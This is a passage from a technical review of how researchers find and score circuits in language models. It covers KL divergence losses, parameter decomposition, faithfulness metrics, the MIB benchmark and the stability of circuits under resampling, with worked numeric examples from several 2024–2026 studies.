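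Li and Janson give the example of a model that finds a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that makes its predictions neither better nor worse on average. The model without the noise would be a good explanation if judged by its loss on labels, but not if judged by its KL divergence from the original model. A circuit can also have a lower loss on labels than the full model if the model gives up some accuracy on the task to do better elsewhere, but it can't have a lower KL divergence, because the full model's divergence from itself is zero.

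KL divergence also has the practical advantage of using the model's probability for every possible next word, whereas a dataset gives only the one that occurred. If the model predicted text almost perfectly, its output would be a good substitute for the unknown true distribution, and KL divergence and cross-entropy would nearly agree as losses. Li and Janson point out that GPT-2 is far from this, since larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 lower. Results found with one loss therefore may not hold for the other.

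### Splitting up the weights

Edge Pruning and optimal ablation take the model's heads and MLP layers as given. *Parameter decomposition* also learns what the parts are. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early version, says that research on degeneracy directly inspired it. If a network doesn't use some part of its weights on an input, changing that part doesn't affect the output, so the weights are degenerate in that direction for that input. The method looks for these directions without being told which inputs to group together.

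Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Given an activation $a$, piece $c$ measures how strongly $a$ points along $V_c$ and writes that amount in the direction $U_c$. With a mask $m_c$ on each piece, the output becomes

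$$\sum_c m_c\,U_c\,(V_c \cdot a)$$

Masking a piece of the weights therefore has the same effect as scaling one number inside the network towards zero. This is still an intervention on a mediator, much like partial zero ablation, except that training optimises for pieces whose removal is harmless when the model isn't using them.

A second network predicts the *causal importance* $g_c$ of every piece at every token, from 0 for an unnecessary piece to 1 for a necessary one. The loss combines the KL divergence of the masked model from the original with penalties on importance, on how often each piece matters, and on the size of the remainder.

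The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of them had non-zero importance at a given token.

The original model's cross-entropy on held-out text was 2.71. With random masks on the unimportant pieces it was 2.84, and with those pieces removed it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached 2.84 after 27% of its training, and 3.02 after 8%.

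Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with *transcoders*, networks that imitate an MLP layer using few active units. Transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations, not the model's final output. The new method gave a lower cross-entropy for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives, so part of it came from the choice of loss. The new method was still more robust than transcoders when the test objective differed from the training objective.

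### Random and adversarial masks

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever of the unimportant pieces the researcher removes, wholly or partly. Removing them all together would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. For a piece with importance $g_c$, the mask can take any value from $g_c$ to 1.

They can't test every combination, so they test two kinds of mask. For *random masks*, they draw each value uniformly from its permitted range. For *adversarial masks*, they start from permitted values and use gradient ascent to find the combination that does the most damage.

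Applying the requirement to whole heads changes the result in the four-token example, and the search now keeps the name mover and the general name head. If the circuit contains only the general name head, the worst mask removes the name mover and leaves the negative head in place, giving a KL divergence of 0.394. If it contains only the name mover, the worst case is 0.317. If it contains both, the worst case is still 0.056. With the same penalty of 0.1 per head, the totals are 0.494, 0.417 and 0.256, compared with 0.300 for all three heads.

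Random masks can miss pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 1 to Mary's logit and another subtracts 1, and a decomposition marks both as unimportant. Removing both changes nothing. Random masks give an average KL divergence of about 0.012, whereas removing only the piece that adds 1 gives 0.086. With ten such pairs, random masks typically move the logit by about 1.3, because most of the changes offset each other, but the worst mask removes only the ten pieces that add 1 and lowers the logit by 10.

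In the real decomposition, the adversarial search did more damage the longer it ran:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition therefore meets the strict requirement only when the search for damaging masks is weak. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. A mask built to destroy the output may also create activations that no ordinary prompt produces, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to missing parts of the mechanism.

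The choice of masks made a large difference to the circuits they extracted. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the learned pieces fixed and looked for the smallest set that still predicted "her", with different masks during the search:

| Masks used in the search | Pieces kept | P(her) with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values only | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
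| Random | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two pathways, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" and one detecting the verb "lost". When their importance values are used as masks, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also work for "The lady lost". These results could easily lead a researcher to mistake part of the mechanism for the whole. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces are enough to favour "her" but don't suppress the other pathways that would predict something else.

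A test on closing brackets shows the same problem in the full model. After "< u , v", removing certain second-layer attention pieces at "v" lowers the full model's probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In the extracted circuit, the probability stays near 1 after the same removal if the importance values serve as masks. With adversarial masks, it falls to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

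These circuits came from a cross-entropy loss on one label, not from the KL loss that produced the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues treat a score far above the original model's as a further sign that a circuit is unfaithful. But the 150-piece circuit also overshoots, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 with its importance values as masks and 0.999 with random ones. The label loss doesn't penalise this, because it falls whenever the probability of "her" rises. If we compare only "her" with everything else, the probability of 0.895 from the six pieces implies a KL divergence of at least 0.32 from the original model, and 0.999 implies about 2. The larger circuit is more robust, but a KL loss at that position would have penalised it for giving "her" too high a probability. The researcher chooses how to sample the masks separately from what the loss compares, and both choices affect the circuit.

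### Open-ended text and general language machinery

KL divergence is most useful when there is no pair of answers to compare. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used it on prompts such as a request to imagine humans living underwater. They let the intact model write a reply, gave the ablated model the same words, and averaged the divergence over the $T$ tokens of the reply:

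$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\Vert\, q_t\big)$$

Because both models read the same words at every step, an early difference between them can't change the text that follows and inflate the score. But a low average doesn't guarantee that the ablated model would write a similar reply by itself. The average can also hide a large divergence at a crucial token. If the divergence is 2 nats at the one token that contains the answer and zero at the other 99, the average is only 0.02 nats.

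The study ranked attention heads by *synergy*, the information that two heads' activity carries jointly but neither carries alone. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, it instead ranked *experts*, sub-networks that the model switches on selectively. In four open models, removing the most synergistic parts first changed the output more than removing parts in random order. This shows that these parts affect the text, but not whether they affect its reasoning, grammar or style. In a more specific experiment, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the parts lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random parts.

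A KL loss rewards keeping every component that affects the output, so a circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" can include a lot of general language machinery, such as the general name head. How much of this machinery the circuit includes also depends on the prompts. A fitted constant can replace the general name head as long as the next word is a name in every prompt. If the dataset also includes sentences that continue with a verb or an article, the head's output has to vary, so no single constant can replace it.

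## Scoring a finished circuit

To check whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and compare the output with the full model's. They have to choose a metric, a replacement value for the ablated activations and a way of averaging over prompts, and each choice can change the score a great deal.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $G$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Write $m(C)$ for the average of the metric over the prompts when the researcher keeps only $C$. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

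$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair this with *completeness*, which ablates the circuit and keeps everything else:

$$\frac{m(G \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal completeness score is 0, because the model without the circuit should perform no better than the fully ablated model.

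A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing it could do without. Removing one component at a time can't establish this, because a component with a backup inside the circuit would look useless. The test therefore lets the researcher first remove a set $K$ of other components. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some $K$ for which

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))\,\big|$$

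is large. Removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing, but removing it after the other input does, so both inputs pass.

In the four-token example, the full model has a logit difference of 3, and removing all three heads reduces it to 2. If the metric is instead $-\mathrm{KL}$, the faithfulness formula becomes $1 - \mathrm{KL}(C)/\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)$, where each KL is the divergence from the full model.

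| Heads kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness by logit difference | KL divergence | Faithfulness by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Name mover and negative head | 3 | 1 | 0.317 | 0.60 |
| Name mover and general name head | 4 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.93 |
| Name mover | 4 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.88 |
| General name head | 2 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.89 |
| Negative head | 1 | −1 | 1.437 | −0.84 |
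| None | 2 | 0 | 0.783 | 0 |

With logit difference, a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out a component that lowers the model's logit difference, and it scores below 0 if it favours the wrong answer more than the fully ablated model does. A KL score can also fall below 0, when the circuit's output is further from the model's than the fully ablated output is. It can't exceed 1, because KL divergence is never negative.

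Which circuits look good also depends on the metric. Together, the name mover and the negative head score perfectly by logit difference, although they make "the" exactly as likely as "Mary". The general name head scores 0 by logit difference but 0.89 by KL.

When components affect the metric independently, as these heads affect the logit difference, faithfulness and completeness always add up to 1, so completeness adds no information. It becomes informative when components interact. If a circuit contains only one of the two inputs to an OR gate, the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce the behaviour alone, so both scores are 1. With an AND gate, neither can, so both scores are 0.

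Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that are both faithful and complete. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the metric was logit difference. They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. With their best method for scoring neurons, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures.

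### The IOI circuit's 87%

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. This figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, which equals $f(C)$ if the fully ablated model's logit difference is zero. They kept the circuit's heads at the token positions where the circuit uses them and replaced other head outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

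Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit, not whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from single prompts, not averages | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
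| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Steadily higher |
| Use only sentences where the right name comes second | Higher than where it comes first |
| Average the percentages, not the logit differences | Much higher |

The result for edges is the most troubling, because the circuit that Wang and colleagues described is a set of connections. Ablating heads leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those outside the hypothesis, such as direct connections from the previous token heads to the name movers. Removing these extra connections tests the hypothesis as stated, and the circuit then scores higher than the full model. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

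Not all of the other results show an error in the circuit. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, the circuit can score well without the components that make the model predict a name, but with zero ablation it has to include them. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

Miller and colleagues give an example from one of the tiny compiled transformers on which ACDC had done better with zero ablation. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt of a given length. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys the information. In the earlier comparison, this edge counted as part of the correct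 circuit, although the search used activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and made every method work on edges, ACDC, learned masks and importance scoring all recovered the circuit perfectly.

The accuracy of a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays depends heavily on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. It is 0% when the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and much higher when they are averages. Activations from the other athlete push the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas averages leave even a fully ablated model guessing, with about 33% accuracy. The 0% doesn't refute the original study, which only aimed to find where the model looks up the fact.

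Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit's edges by ablating them, and doing so at specific positions if the circuit specifies them. For the other choices, they see no single right answer. They compared seven earlier studies on six such choices, and no two had used the same combination.

### Averaging before or after dividing

The order of averaging and dividing matters for a whole circuit, as it does for a single patch, and averaging first can also hide errors. Suppose we test a circuit on two prompts:

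| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.25 | 3 | 187.5% |

If we average the logit differences across the two prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 3/3.25, or 92%, of the model's logit difference. If we divide for each prompt and then average the two percentages, it recovers 187.5%. The first figure is close to 100% because the circuit's errors mostly cancel: its logit difference is 1.5 too low on one prompt and 1 too high on the other.

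In the IOI test, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

Dividing averages is the safer of the two for a single summary, but it needs to be reported with a measure of error on each prompt, such as the average absolute difference, which is 1.25 in the example. Average KL divergence also prevents this cancellation, because a good match on one prompt can't offset a bad match on another.

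### A benchmark with two scores

Researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals, finding components that help with a task and finding all components that affect it. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores each goal separately. It compares search methods on IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 small and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and the final scores come from a private test set.

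A method supplies a series of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is the largest proportion of the model's edges that the circuit may contain. The benchmark computes $f$ for each one, with logit difference as the metric, and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) rewards a high logit difference, so higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) penalises any departure from the model's logit difference, so 0 is best. Neither requires the researcher to pick a single circuit size. They also replace a separate test of minimality, since a method scores better if its circuits work at small sizes.

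However, this reward for small circuits is weak. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges determine only a tenth of the area. Suppose a method's circuits score 0 until they reach a certain size and 1 from then on. Its CMD is about 0.008 if that size is 1% of the edges and 0.015 if it is 2%. A difference of less than 0.01 can therefore mean that one method needs twice as many edges as another. A method whose circuits score 0 at every measured size up to 50% of the edges has a CMD of 0.75, and random circuits have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

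Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives some of the results on IOI, with one entry from each team below the older methods:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
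| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

A CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 can't come from the same series of circuits, because if faithfulness averages 1.85 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 is at least 0.85. The series presumably differ because ranking edges by their signed effects favours helpful edges, while ranking by absolute effects also keeps harmful ones. A method that leads on both scores has therefore produced a good ranking of edges for each purpose, rather than a single circuit that scores well on both.

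Among the older methods, EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both scores. Versions that blend activations, and Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, came close on CMD but needed more time or memory. Circuits built from whole nodes did badly, probably because including a node brings in all of its outgoing edges. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. On a transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching had an area under the curve of 0.28 for finding the right edges, compared with 0.44 for random scores. They suggest it may have done worse because it used fewer examples and tested each edge separately.

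The benchmark also favours methods that search with corrupted activations, because its test uses them too. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with corrupted activations, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with fitted constants. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson recommend learning them together with the circuit.

In the competition, the hybrid ensemble did best on CPR. It averages the scores from three versions of EAP and from an edge-pruning run that starts from EAP-IG scores. Stable-edge selection did especially well on CMD. It discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between resamples of the training data, reserves part of the circuit for edges with positive effects, and solves an optimisation problem to choose the final set. However, it did worse than plain EAP on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with a CMD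 of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP uses a single backward pass that treats the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants.

CPR has no upper limit, and the hybrid ensemble's score of 2.43 means that its circuits favor the right name far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote the answer, but they misdescribe how GPT-2 small works in the same way as the ACDC circuits with logit differences above 15. CMD avoids this problem, but it still measures only the two answers.

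### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers can also use a faithfulness score to choose between two circuits of the same size. Geng and colleagues tested how often choosing this way selects the worse circuit. They scored each circuit by its negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For this second measure, the excluded edges always carried activations from other prompts, with three draws per prompt. On the greater-than task, they measured the share of valid year endings instead.

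A "better" circuit here is one with a higher second score. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, it may not be closer to the true mechanism, since a circuit can give the right answers through a different one. The second score is also pass/fail, whereas KL compares whole distributions, so the two metrics are bound to disagree sometimes.

In the controlled experiment, Geng and colleagues altered known circuits directly instead of using a search method. They replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit's components with others from outside the circuit, using 30 random seeds for each amount. The known circuits were the human-found ones for IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms, and ten from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known mechanisms. When the KL score also used activations from other prompts, it gave the worse circuit the better score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs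 on the human-studied tasks and in 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench.

Using zero ablation in the KL score raised the rate on the greater-than task to 53.4%. Part of this increase comes from the design, because the second score still used activations from other prompts, and a circuit that scores well with one replacement may not with the other.

The metric also mattered, but which one did better depended on the task. With zero ablation, logit difference misranked 79% of the edited IOI pairs and KL 20%. On greater-than, logit difference misranked 25% and KL 53%. Geng and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better even when it exceeds the full model's, so their test of this metric is closer to CPR than to CMD.

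They then compared circuits from four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and learned edge masks. Each method ran with 30 seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, and returned circuits the same size as the reference. The table covers pairs of circuits from the same method on the four human-studied tasks, scored by KL. The loss is the average gap in the second score among misranked pairs, in percentage points.

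| Method | Misranked, other prompts' activations | Loss | Misranked, zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The loss of 11.75 points, by far the largest in the table, came from one method under zero ablation. The median loss across all four methods was 1.67 points with zero ablation and 0.67 with activations from other prompts. On a task like IOI, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and another set of test prompts might reverse their order.

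Larger losses are better evidence of a problem. Of the 5,316 pairs, the KL score misranked 36 by at least 5 points when ablation used activations from other prompts, and 506 when it used zeros. Researchers who use the same sensible ablation throughout will rarely lose much by following the KL score, but those who select circuits with zeros run a real risk of a large loss.

Changing the metric didn't help much with these discovered circuits. With activations from other prompts, KL misranked 18.0% of the pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. On InterpBench, logit difference did clearly worse, misranking 21.7% of the pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference.

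In this study, the reference circuits only set the size of the circuits and the starting point for the edits. The second score determines which of two circuits is better, even when one is the reference. Docstring circuits of the reference size usually fail to give the model's answer, whether found by researchers or by a search, so rankings on that task mostly compare circuits that fail. The main result doesn't depend on that task, because the IOI reference nearly always agrees with the model, and KL still misranked 22% of the discovered IOI pairs with activations from other prompts.

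To find out why misranking happens, Geng and colleagues picked 100 misranked pairs with gaps of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded edges. For 96 pairs, they found a set of edges that, when restored, gave the better circuit the better KL score on both the validation and the test prompts. This supports the idea that the replacement activations disturb the circuit's own components. The evidence is weaker than the 96% success rate makes it seem, because the search could try up to 50 sets per pair, and restored signals may supply information that the circuit can't compute.

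### Removing the circuit and comparing it with controls

Given these problems, it makes sense to check a circuit in ways that don't depend on one faithfulness score. The simplest check is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, as in the completeness formula. If the behaviour survives, something outside the circuit can produce it.

The intact model may use the circuit even if performance survives the circuit's removal, because backup heads may have taken over. A collapse in performance doesn't prove that the circuit is specific to the task either, since removing a few dozen arbitrary heads might also ruin the output. The result needs to be compared with the effect of removing random sets of the same number of heads.

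The same applies when keeping the circuit. For the benchmark's random circuits, Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score between −1 and 1 and averaged the results over three seeds. These circuits are easy to beat, because a few random edges seldom form a path from the input to the output. Geng and colleagues' edited circuits are harder to beat, because they keep part of the known circuit. Exchanging 75% of the IOI circuit's edges lowered its agreement with the model from 99% to 48%, about the same as guessing between two names. On one InterpBench task, though, agreement fell only from 97% to 90%. A score of 97% on that task is weak evidence for a circuit, because one made mostly of arbitrary edges does nearly as well.

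Researchers can also ablate heads cumulatively. They rank the heads by patching score, remove the top head, then the top two, and so on, and measure the behaviour after each step. They then repeat this with *control heads* that had low patching scores. The controls should come from the same layers, because removing a head from an early layer can disturb more of the later computation. If the behaviour declines much faster when the top-ranked heads are removed, those heads matter together as well as individually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing heads in order of synergy and in random order.

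The whole curve is more informative than its end point. Accuracy can stay flat until the model's answer changes, so plotting the logit difference beside it helps show whether the heads each contribute part of the effect or compensate for one another. Running the same ablations on an unrelated task helps distinguish damage to the behaviour from damage to the whole model.

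## Testing whether the same circuit comes back

A search returns one circuit from one set of prompts. If a second set of prompts from the same source gives different edges, we can't tell from the first circuit's high faithfulness score which edges the model relies on.

### A circuit as an estimate

Most searches average an edge's effects on each available prompt to estimate its mean effect over all the prompts that count as the task. They then keep the edges with the highest averages, so a small difference between averages can determine whether an edge is kept or dropped.

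Suppose a search scores four edges on four prompts and keeps the best three:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2.75 |

The circuit is A, B and C. To find out how much it depends on these prompts, we can draw four prompts at random from the same four, allowing repeats, and search again. Statisticians call this a *bootstrap*. If the draw gives prompts 2, 2, 3 and 4, the averages become 8.75, 6.25, 1 and 4.25, and the circuit is now A, B and D.

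The usual measure of overlap between two sets of edges $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Here the circuits share two of their four distinct edges, so the index is 0.5, although only one of the three edges in each circuit has changed. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 score 0.67, and they must share 89 to reach 0.8. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small would share about 30 and score 0.015. A difference in size also limits the index, so a circuit of 10 edges can't score above 0.1 against a circuit of 100, even if the larger one contains all 10.

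### Where the instability enters

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) looked for instability at each stage of this process, starting with the exact effect of single edges in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds to the variation already present between prompts.

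Averaging over $n$ prompts divides this variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the circuit can still be stable. If an edge's effects have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the average is uncertain by about 10% after 100 prompts and 3% after 1,000. The edges that might enter or leave the circuit with a new sample of prompts are those whose averages lie close to the cut-off, like C and D in the example.

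To test whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients over blended prompts, on 100 bootstrap samples per task and on new prompts from the same generators. In the table, "disagreement" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new prompts | Disagreement, bootstrap | Disagreement, new prompts |
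|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
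| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The mean overlap was 0.56 for bootstrap samples and 0.79 for new prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But new samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, so something else probably differed between the two experiments. The disagreement on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also fell from 0.66 to 0.15, which resampling alone wouldn't explain.

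They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject–verb agreement passes, and its perfect score probably means little, because seven of eight settings in a separate test on that model and task returned a circuit with a single edge.

Search settings can change the resulting circuit even more than the prompts do. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of gradient estimate, averaging method and replacement value in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and measured each circuit's overlap with a "median" circuit. The lowest overlaps were 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on IOI.

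These figures come from very small circuits. On IOI, 0.071 means that a circuit of nine edges and one of six had one edge in common. On greater-than, a circuit of ten edges shared three with one of 28, and the overlap would have been below 0.36 even if it had shared all ten. The IOI circuits were also poor. All five that used activations from corrupted prompts disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, and their KL divergences were identical to two digits. We would expect this if the selected edges hardly affected the output, in which case the choice between them was close to arbitrary. The result shows that these settings don't recover a reliable circuit, but we can infer little from it about how stable a good circuit would be.

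A larger test on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small had more favourable results. Across 330 circuits found with many different settings, only 464 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges appeared. About half of those 464 were in at least a tenth of the circuits, and fewer than ten were in more than 80%. The searches therefore selected edges from the same small part of the model, but rarely the same edges. The Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so it can't show whether the few frequent edges account for most of the effect.

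### Better weights for the gradients

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages its gradients. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ steps. Let $a^k$ be an edge's activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient of the metric there. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, while the paper's alternative, *conductance-based EAP* or CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change that occurs in that step:

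$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\cdot(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

The paper gives an example in which this changes the ranking. One edge's activation rises by ⅓, 1 and ⅓ in three steps, while the metric's slope is 1, 0 and 1. Its largest movement happens where the metric is flat, so it contributes only ⅔. Another edge's activation rises by 1 in each step with a constant slope of ⅓, so it contributes 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives the weaker edge 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and ranks it above the stronger one. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.)

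To compare the methods, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. They used each method to find a circuit for each sample, then measured the overlap between all six pairs of circuits. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much.

CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful, though. The proof that CEAP ranks edges correctly applies to branches whose effects add up, but a circuit test patches many edges at once in a non-linear network, where effects may not add up. Repeatable scores are useful but not enough, since a method that returned the same edges for every task would have perfect overlap and explain nothing. CEAP avoids that problem because its circuits reached low error on the tasks.

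### Different sentences, different edges

Rewording the prompts changes which circuit is found, and better scoring can't prevent this. When *Demystifying Variance* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

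In one pair of prompts, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, and the two shared 164. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. The margin was 0.07 with that prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the first prompt's circuit, meaning the wrong forms got more probability.

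The paper concludes that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. A weaker conclusion fits this example better. In the sentence about senators, the model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural across six words, while in the other sentence the subject is the last word. It isn't surprising that the two need different connections, even though a linguist would class both as agreement. Milder rewording changed the circuits less in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, where circuits for paraphrased IOI and greater-than prompts had a mean overlap of 0.80.

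Edges C and D in the opening example behave the same way if prompts 1 and 3 share one template and prompts 2 and 4 share another. A circuit found by averaging over both templates may contain only one of the two edges, depending on the proportion of each template. Searching each template separately would show that C and D are both important, but on different prompts. The paper also proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit.

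Training a model with sparse weights, which tends to give smaller circuits, didn't increase the overlap between templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the mean overlap was 0.34 in the model with the fewest non-zero weights and 0.37 in a dense model.

### How much of the variation comes from the metric

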